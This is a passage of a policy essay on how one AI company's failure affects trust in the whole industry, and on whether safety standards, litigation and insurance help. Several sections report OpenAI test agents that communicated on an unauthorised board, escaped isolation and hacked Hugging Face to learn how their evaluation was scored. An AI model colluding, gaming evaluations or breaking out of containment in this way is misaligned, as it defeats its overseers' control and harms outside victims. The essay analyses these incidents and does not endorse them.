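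Other studies found that competitors can gain. *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) found that a bankruptcy lowered the value of the bankrupt company's competitors by about 1 per cent on average, but raised it in industries with few companies and little debt. After air crashes, some passengers also seem to switch to other airlines. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that the shares of airlines that flew many of the same routes as the crashed carrier did better than those of airlines that flew few of them. Freedman and colleagues mention another study of crashes, which found little or no effect on demand.

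After a crash, passengers can often tell whether other airlines have the same problem, because flying is a familiar technology and investigators in most countries publish the cause. Toy buyers in 2007 couldn't see lead in paint. AI looks more like toys in this respect. But few companies make frontier AI, and a customer unhappy with one chatbot can switch to another within minutes, which should help competitors.

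### How people judge AI after one fails

Several experiments suggest that people generalise more readily about AI than about other people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on mistakes in government services. After an AI system made a mistake, participants thought worse of other AI systems. A human official's mistake affected their view of other officials less. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports the same difference in four further experiments. People apparently generalise more about AI because they think it is inflexible and can't learn from its errors.

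*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested how deliberate wrongdoing affects people's moral judgments. Participants read about an assistant at an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing happened. Half of the participants read that the assistant was a chatbot, and half that it was human. They then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to behave morally or immorally.

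In the first study, with 720 participants, the bad assistant lowered opinions of its whole group about equally whether it was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and the researchers asked about all AIs or all humans. People thought worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but a human Ezal didn't lower their opinion of humanity. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as outsiders who are all much alike.

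This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because everyone has met thousands of humans and one bad human assistant adds almost nothing to what they know. Under the simple updating model, people should learn more from one example of something unfamiliar. The experiments also measure people's opinions of AI systems just after they have read an invented story. They don't show whether a hospital would cancel a contract with Google because of something OpenAI's model did, but they do make it more plausible that people would judge AI as a whole rather than one company.

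### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest recent test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

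OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, and much of the early reaction was about OpenAI itself. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI but found it astonishing that the models had done all this on their own. When OpenAI published its account of the failures in August, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) welcomed the transparency, but its summary added that "real trust in its people would be better". California later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

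Concern spread beyond the company responsible. Chris Cagnazzi, an executive at the technology company Presidio, told Alspach's publication that it was "extremely scary" that a leading AI company could lose control of a model like this. If one of the best-resourced developers can't contain its agents, it is natural to wonder whether smaller ones can. Within weeks, the security industry was debating controls on AI agents in general, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026).

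OpenAI also presented the break-in as a lesson for everyone, and its description supplied the headline of Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. OpenAI may well be right, but a company at fault has an obvious reason to describe its failure as a problem for the whole industry. Union Carbide's chairman did the same after Bhopal: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." His competitors came to agree. A vice president of Dow Chemical said Bhopal had taught companies that they could have the best record in the world and still be hurt by someone else's accident.

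So far, people have mostly blamed OpenAI for the break-in but worried about AI agents from every company. There is little sign that this worry has hurt other companies' sales. Surveys show that Americans' views of AI worsened during 2026 while use kept growing, but the surveys can't separate the effect of this incident from everything else. The break-in killed nobody, and Hugging Face, the most direct victim, was an AI company whose chief executive spoke about OpenAI without hostility. An incident that hurt thousands of ordinary people would be a harsher test of trust in the industry.

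The third premise is therefore plausible but too general. A failure is likely to damage other AI companies when its cause looks like common practice and those companies can't quickly show that they are different. When the cause is clearly specific to one company, competitors may lose nothing or even gain.

### When a certified company fails

Advocates of standards hope that a certificate would protect careful companies when another company fails. But if the company that fails is also certified, people might doubt every other company that holds the certificate.

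Suppose that five frontier developers hold the same safety certificate. Customers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the certifier is strict and a 20 per cent chance that it is lax. If it is strict, each developer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. If it is lax, each has a 10 per cent chance. In the first year, exactly one of the five fails. Customers' estimate of the chance that the certifier is lax rises from 20 to 63 per cent. Their estimate of the yearly risk at each of the other four developers rises from 2.8 to about 6.7 per cent, although none of those four has changed anything.

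If 100 companies were certified, about one would fail each year under a strict certifier and about ten under a lax one, so a single failure in a year would be strong evidence that the certifier is strict. Frontier AI has too few developers for this to help much, and its first certificate would be easy to discredit.

Akerlof described this danger in schools, which certify their students' abilities to employers. If employers don't believe a school's grades, its talented students suffer along with the rest. German carmakers had a similar problem because they shared a national brand. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the Volkswagen research advises companies that have long shared a reputation to plan for when it turns bad. However, "Made in Germany" is not a standard, since nobody checked BMW's emissions before awarding it the label.

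The most direct evidence comes from the chemical industry, and it suggests the opposite. Barnett and King's results suggest that accidents at companies in the Responsible Care programme did less harm to the rest of the industry than accidents at other companies. One possible reason is that members had to tell local communities about the risks of their plants, and they gave thousands of plant tours. People who already know an accident is possible learn less when one happens. Members could also reassure the public together afterwards. But Responsible Care had no independent certification during the period studied, so the study can't show what happens when a certifier has vouched for the company that fails.

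Even without a certificate, one company's failure casts suspicion on all AI companies if customers can't tell them apart. A discredited certificate may therefore leave careful companies roughly where they started, though they would be worse off if they had let it replace the separate reputations they had built. A certifier can reduce that risk by publishing each company's test results along with the certificate, so that customers who stop trusting the certificate can still judge each company by its results.

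## Social and ethical consequences of lost trust

The fourth premise is that a loss of trust in AI would do serious harm. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives a common version of this premise, warning that without trust, users and citizens may reject even the most powerful systems. That rejection would be harmful only if the systems were worth using.

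Lost trust does harm when people reject AI that would have helped them. Suppose a hospital's AI scan reader finds 20 tumours a year that its radiologists would have missed. If patients refuse to let the hospital use it, 20 people a year miss out on an early diagnosis. Now suppose another hospital's reader misses 20 tumours that its radiologists would have caught. Those patients suffer because the hospital trusted a bad product. More distrust would have helped them, as it would have helped the voters who believed a chatbot's wrong answers about the midterms. Harm from misplaced trust can also support the case for standards, but it is not a consequence of lost trust.

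### Refusing a safer car

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Its taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers.

Waymo chose the method for this comparison, but an independent study found a similar result. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. It counted only those that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

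hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a March 2026 US poll of 2,081 people in which 53 per cent were unwilling to use a robotaxi. Trust remained limited even when the pollsters asked people to imagine that the cars were completely safe, so better safety figures alone would probably not persuade everyone. Riding in a driverless car might persuade some people, but only 5 per cent of US adults had done so by February, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). In a survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center, those who had ridden in one were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone in one, though some of them presumably tried it because they were already comfortable.

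On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May led to an earlier restriction and corrective changes, but that the cars kept entering construction zones afterwards. Waymo replied that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused its driverless freeway rides in other states.

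The ban looks much more like sound caution than distrust. It covers one company on one type of road, follows a failed attempt to repair a fault, and will end when Waymo can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The 82 per cent figure doesn't count against the ban, because Waymo's comparison didn't include human drivers on freeways.

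If a ban on the whole service had moved all of those half a million rides to cars with human drivers, and the rides averaged five miles, Waymo's figures imply that there would have been about eight more injury crashes a week. The fourth premise predicts this kind of harm, and the regulator avoided it by limiting the ban to freeways.

People disagree about how safe is safe enough. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua's magazine that a wider rollout would require cars that are "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. He also pointed out that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from past miles may describe a different product. The head of an association of state road safety officials objects, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human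 drivers cause. The objection is strong, since people will be killed or hurt in every year spent waiting for a near-perfect car. But there is a reason to be stricter with software, because a fault in Waymo's can send three cars into the same road closure, while a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver.

### A rejection that lasts

Genetically modified (GM) food is the usual example of a technology that lost the public's trust and never regained it. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* reports surveys that asked people across Europe whether GM food should be encouraged. The table gives the percentage who agreed, among those with an opinion.

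| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

By 2010, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one across the EU. Six member states had banned GM crops, while six others grew them on about 95,000 hectares in 2009, less than 0.1 per cent of the world total. A 2015 law gave every member state the right to refuse cultivation.

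The law has outlasted the peak of public concern. In a later EU survey, 27 per cent of respondents were concerned about GM ingredients, less than half the 2010 level, according to an industry website quoted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops. GMWatch thinks officials who take this as acceptance are deluding themselves.

The European Commission report attributes the wider crisis of confidence of the 1990s to BSE ("mad cow disease"), contaminated blood and other apparent failures of regulation. People who had watched officials mishandle the safety of beef had some reason to doubt them about GM maize, even though GM food had not poisoned anyone. The first EU directive on releasing GM organisms dates from 1990, so having rules early was not enough to prevent this distrust.

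Distrust is only part of the explanation, however. In *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, Gaskell found that Europeans judged each application of biotechnology separately and supported those they found useful, rather than opposing the technology as a whole. The first GM foods offered shoppers very little benefit. In the 2010 survey, which Gaskell also led, perceived safety was by far the best predictor of support, but people still distinguished between types of genetic modification. While 55 per cent supported apples modified with genes from apples or closely related plants, 33 per cent supported apples with genes from other species.

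AI is better placed to avoid lasting rejection than GM food was, because about half of American adults already use chatbots and presumably benefit from them. Lasting rejection is more likely for uses that benefit someone other than the people affected, such as software that denies insurance claims. Rejection would also do more harm in some fields than in others. European shoppers who avoided GM food had plenty of other things to eat, and it is hard to show that they were worse off, but patients who lost access to an AI that reads scans well might have no equally good alternative.

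### Doubting genuine evidence

Because AI can now produce convincing fake recordings, known as deepfakes, people can more easily deny real ones. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how it could work at the International Criminal Court. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order could claim that someone had cloned his voice. Even if the judges did not believe him, he could delay the trial and force the prosecution into an expensive dispute between experts.

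*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the dividend as a probability. Suppose that a recording has no digital signature proving its origin, and that a deepfake detector has passed it. The chance that it is genuine is

(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)],

where π is the share of all recordings that are fake, c the share of genuine ones that carry a signature, f the share of genuine ones that the detector wrongly flags, and s the share of fakes that it catches. The liar's dividend is one minus this number.

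In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recordings, 100 are fake, and a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. If nobody signs recordings and the detector catches 80 fakes, 855 genuine recordings and 20 fakes pass, so a liar can claim a 2 per cent chance that any recording that passed is fake. If better forgeries mean that the detector catches only 20 fakes, that chance rises to 9 per cent. If people then start signing 90 per cent of genuine recordings, nobody can plausibly deny the signed ones, but only about 86 unsigned genuine recordings pass, along with 80 fakes. A liar can now claim a 48 per cent chance that an unsigned recording that passed is fake. Signing therefore protects a broadcaster with modern equipment but makes it easier to dismiss a genuine recording from a witness whose old phone cannot sign it.

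*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on whether politicians benefit in practice from lying that a true story is fake. More than 15,000 American adults took part between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive, or watched a video of it. Some then saw a reply in which the politician falsely called the story fake.

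The politician's false claim worked against written reports. In one study, it cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. It worked better than silence or an apology, and it won over some supporters of the other party. It worked against video in only one of four tests. The claim did not reduce trust in the media, but even among participants who saw no such claim, only 23 to 33 per cent trusted the media.

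The results for video may be out of date, because far fewer people had seen a convincing deepfake in 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) have since run a new experiment at the University of Würzburg. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake* reports that politicians who dismissed a genuine video as a deepfake got higher ratings for competence and credibility than those who apologised. Viewers who saw the denial were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video. The comparison with an apology slightly overstates the benefit of lying, because an apology confirms the offence.

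According to a summary of *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), partisan bias affects how people judge genuine political videos more than how they judge fakes. Warnings may not help much, because some of the most widely used measures against misinformation also make people more sceptical in general (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025).

The liar's dividend is a real social harm, but it supports the fourth premise less than it seems to. The harm comes from how well AI can imitate reality, and it would exist even if everyone trusted every AI company. Standards for signing recordings could reduce it if they also covered cheap phones, but standards for a chatbot's accuracy would not affect it.

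### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters. A family could have to repay a whole year's allowance because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

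From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found that the official was not told why an application had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that the administration's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million.

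Officials, not the model, demanded the repayments, under a harsh reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. But the model selected people for this treatment, and nobody checked whether its selections were fair. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

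The effect on trust is harder to measure. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again in the election that March. Trust in Dutch politics fell sharply over the next two years, but the country was also coming out of the pandemic and going through its longest coalition talks. The connection is much clearer for the families. A parent who had to repay €30,000 because of a form has good reason not to claim the next benefit, even if she is entitled to it. Her distrust is a further harm caused by the tax administration's conduct, which no campaign to restore confidence would have corrected.

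### Consent, fairness and responsibility

Some ethical arguments for standards don't depend on anyone losing trust.

People can consent to a risk only if they can find out roughly how large it is and are free to refuse it. According to the IIHS study, American companies have to report crashes involving driverless cars but not the miles those cars travel, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. Another company, Zoox, had ten crashes serious enough to count. That would be a poor record over one million miles but a good one over twenty million, and passengers can't tell which is closer to the truth. Pedestrians can't even refuse the risk. Nobody asks them to consent to human drivers either, but voters can do so on their behalf through the laws on licences and insurance. Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's governing board, wants California to let residents vote on driverless cars, according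 to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. Without crash rates for every company, those voters could not assess the risk they were being asked to accept.

Distrust affects people unfairly because only some can avoid the systems they distrust. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can close it, but a job applicant can't choose the software that sorts CVs, and a Dutch parent could not choose another tax administration. Distrust therefore protects people with alternatives but only makes the rest anxious, although the rest often have more to lose. A well-tested model might still treat a foreign parent better than a prejudiced official would, so this unfairness is not a reason to reject automation. It is a reason to make checks strictest where people cannot opt out, and to measure a system's error rate for each group as well as overall.

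The third problem is what philosophers call the "responsibility gap". In the Dutch case, the developers could say that their model only selected files, and the officials could say that they only applied the rules to the files they received. The judges could say that parliament had written the law, and the ministers could say that they had relied on their staff. Each excuse is partly true, but together they would leave nobody accountable for the ruin of tens of thousands of families. People chose nationality as a risk factor, and the gap would have been small if someone had decided in advance who had to be able to explain a score and reverse a decision. A standard can assign that duty, but it can't make anyone carry it out.

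### When distrust does good

Distrust also protects people and forces institutions to reform, so a policy of preserving trust could do harm. California's regulator was right not to trust Waymo's first repair. Parents suspected the Dutch tax administration for years before the government admitted they were right.

Whether distrust does any good depends on its target and on how much power the distrustful people or institutions have. Suspicion of a company that keeps failing puts pressure on it, but suspecting every recording mostly helps people with something to hide. California could take Waymo's cars off the freeway and keep them off. The Dutch parents had equally good reason for distrust, but they could neither leave nor make the administration explain itself. Things changed only when a lawyer, a few journalists and two members of parliament obtained the evidence.

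The social half of the fourth premise is therefore true only in a narrower form. Distrust does serious harm when it keeps people from a system that is better than their alternatives, as a ban on all of Waymo's taxis probably would. But in the cases here, the worst damage, to the Dutch parents, came from a system that did not deserve trust, and distrust eventually stopped it. The Netherlands has since set up a public register of government algorithms and, in 2023, a supervisor for them within the data protection authority.

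## Business consequences of lost trust

If people stopped trusting AI, the companies that build and sell it could lose customers and staff, face more lawsuits, and pay more for insurance and capital. Towns could also refuse to let them build data centres. But each of these problems can also arise without any distrust of AI. For example, a family can sue over a real injury, and a bank can turn down a developer that already has too much debt.

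### Sales grew while trust was low

One objection is that AI companies have done very well without the public's trust. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Yet in February most Americans had little or no confidence in AI companies.

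This disproves the simple claim that low trust stops sales. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a trust crisis would hurt business, because there hasn't been one. The Hugging Face break-in also happened in July, so most customers had not yet had time to react. Revenue figures also leave out missed sales. If a more confident public would have bought 10 per cent more, the two companies were missing out on $10 billion a year in sales.

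People can rely on much of what AI produces without trusting the company that made it, because the output is easy to check. A programmer can run the code that a model writes, and an office worker can read a draft before sending it. A hospital can check every result from an AI scan reader only by paying a radiologist to read every scan again, which removes much of the reason to buy one. Fast growth in total AI revenue is therefore weak evidence that buyers trust products whose output is hard to check.

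### What business buyers do

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) uses a US Census Bureau survey of about 1.2 million American firms, in which the most common reason for not using AI was that it did not apply to the business, rather than distrust. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 to 5.4 per cent between September 2023 and February 2024. Few surveys ask businesses directly why they don't buy AI, and companies that sell AI or advice about it pay for many of those that do. The Census Bureau has no such interest. But its survey is old by the standards of this industry, and a manager who distrusts AI might also say that it doesn't apply.

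The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in mid-2025 for *The State of AI in 2025*. 88 per cent said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. About half of those at organisations still using AI had seen it cause at least one problem, most often through inaccuracy. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said their organisation had not begun to extend AI across the whole business. Distrust may explain some of this hesitation, but so may the ordinary difficulty of changing how people work. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents are probably keener on the technology than most managers.

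Distrust can cost a supplier money even when every customer eventually buys. Suppose a start-up offers a scan reader to 20 hospitals for $600,000 a year each. None trusts the start-up's test results, so each spends six months running its own review. All 20 then sign, and a survey would show complete adoption, but the start-up has lost $6 million of its first year's revenue. A large developer can easily wait six months, but a start-up may run out of money first, even if its product is better.

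A certificate that all 20 hospitals accepted would replace 20 reviews with one. This is probably the best business case for a standard, and it holds even without a scandal or crisis. But the certificate has to cover what the hospitals want to know. If it covers only the supplier's management procedures, each hospital will still want to test the product on its own scans.

### Who is suing AI companies

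In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

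Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust. They say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, as Scripps News reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry, but that no system can be perfect.

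The states suing OpenAI are following the approach they used against Meta over children's safety, but the sums at stake are hard to guess. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts Meta's settlement at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI* mentions $942 million won from Meta, perhaps in a different case. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, compared with only eight states suing OpenAI so far.

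These suits are mainly about users who trusted ChatGPT too much. If the states are right, the users would have been safer trusting it less, and OpenAI now faces legal costs because they gave it trust it did not deserve. The suits are therefore good evidence that unsafe products can be expensive for a company, but they are not good evidence that losing users' trust is expensive.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million and a public record of what the agents had done, but Hugging Face did not go to court (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September, accusing it of breaking California's anti-hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST is not seeking damages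 but wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents that the state cites, such as OpenAI's agents entering the software repository RubyGems and taking data from Australian government websites. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging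 Face told it, days later.

California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 of them publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A transparency standard would have to define "loss of control" and specify which cases a company must publish. Without one, OpenAI could argue that the other 50 or so were too minor to mention, and outsiders have no agreed rule for judging that claim.

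The penalty in such a case can be hard to predict. California wants $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the practices it complains of.

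In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This complaint about the attorney general's choice of target may be fair, but it also gives customers a reason to worry about OpenAI's competitors.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI could someday destroy humanity, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta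 to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, as of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

The nonprofits' case is the clearest legal example of a spillover, since they want the same ban for every developer, however carefully it tests its models. A court may well refuse such a sweeping order. Most of the other cases are against OpenAI alone, so lawsuits have so far distinguished between companies better than opinion polls do. OpenAI's costs began before any judgment. Within three weeks of the company announcing the break-in, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) described a crisis that was costing it millions, though that is a small sum in an industry with this much revenue.

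### What counts as reasonable care

Someone harmed by an AI system could also sue its maker for negligence. Broadly, they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For most products, no law specifies what reasonable care requires, so courts look for evidence of what a sensible company would have done. An industry standard is useful evidence because a company that followed it can show that it did what informed people in its field expected, while a company that ignored it has to explain why.

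A company can still be negligent when it follows common practice. In March 1928, two tugboats lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand ruled against the tugs' owners anyway, because a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's point that every major laboratory faces the same challenge would therefore be a weak defence to a negligence claim if the laboratories had all neglected an affordable fix.

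Hand later put the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose that stricter isolation of AI agents during tests costs $3 million a year, and that an escape would cause $100 million of harm. The injured party's expert testifies that isolation would cut the yearly chance of an escape from 6 to 1 per cent. The expected saving is then $5 million a year, more than isolation costs, so leaving it out was negligent. The company's expert says the chance would fall only from 3 to 1 per cent. The expected saving is then $2 million, less than isolation costs, so leaving it out was reasonable. The verdict on the same conduct depends on which expert the jury believes.

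*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. A good, agreed standard for isolating test agents would have narrowed this dispute, because its writers would already have weighed the evidence and decided which forms of isolation are worth their cost. The state could have compared OpenAI's setup with the standard clause by clause, and OpenAI could have used it in its defence. Without one, both sides have to argue about what the standard should have been, knowing that the agents did escape.

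Companies' own promises can partly make up for the lack of agreed standards, but relying on them penalises developers with detailed safety frameworks, because developers with vaguer ones give opponents less to use against them. A common standard would remove some of that disadvantage by applying the same test to everyone.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision, Civil Code section 1714.46, which LASST uses against OpenAI. The rule makes it clearer who can be liable, but a court hearing a negligence claim must still decide how much care was enough.

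Standards can also protect companies that don't deserve it. If large developers wrote a lenient standard, they could cite it in court as evidence that they had been careful. The tugboat ruling allows a judge to reject such evidence, but an injured person would need money and expert witnesses to show that the whole industry was wrong. More predictable liability helps businesses, but everyone else benefits only if the standard is demanding.

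### Why insurers struggle to price AI

Companies usually deal with unpredictable liability by buying insurance. To set a price, an insurer needs to know roughly how often claims will occur and how large they will be, and for AI it often knows neither. If a failure would cost $1 million and its yearly chance is between 0.2 and 5 per cent, the fair annual premium is between $2,000 and $50,000. An insurer that charges the lower price may go bankrupt, while the higher price will attract mainly careless customers because careful ones will find it too expensive. Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" describes a similar effect in used cars, where owners of good cars won't sell at the price buyers offer for a car of unknown quality.

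The other difficulty is that many clients use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million. The table compares faults that occur separately with a single fault in a model that all 1,000 use.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a typical year | About $10 million | None |
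| Claims in the worst year of a hundred | About $18 million | $1,000 million |

At $15,000 per client, the insurer collects $15 million a year. It makes a profit in about 11 years out of 12 if the faults are separate, and in 99 years out of 100 if the fault is shared. In the remaining year, the shared fault causes a loss of $985 million, more than 65 years of premiums. The average loss is the same in both cases, but few insurers could survive a loss that large in one year.

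Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude liabilities from AI. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers adopt, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose policy excludes AI has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, even if its supplier is careful. Chemical companies had similar trouble with insurers after the Bhopal disaster.

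Other companies insure clients who agree to an assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, has written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Independent auditors test an agent against the standard, and the results help determine the insurance. Armilla, which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a system before covering it and can pay out if the system later performs worse. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent at the assessment to 85 per cent a year later, the client could claim for certain resulting losses.

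Such a policy depends on an agreed way of measuring accuracy. Without one, the client and the insurer would dispute every claim. Industry-wide standards would also let insurers pool their records of failures and estimate the odds, but they would do much less about the shared fault. If every company followed the same testing method and it missed a flaw, all 1,000 would have that flaw at once, and the standard might even have made that more likely. Insurers can limit such losses by capping payouts or covering users of several different models, but a government may have to cover the largest losses, as many do for nuclear accidents.

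### Staff and places to build

AI developers depend on a fairly small number of researchers whom competitors would gladly hire. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft because they had lost confidence in the board, rather than in AI. Altman returned within days. The following May, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

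Staff see far more of a company than its customers do, so they can distinguish between employers better than the public can. When researchers leave a company they distrust for one they consider more careful, the move hurts the first company and benefits its competitor, rather than damaging the whole sector. The researchers most worried about safety are often the ones a careless company most needs to keep. The risk of losing them gives developers a reason to behave well even without an agreed standard.

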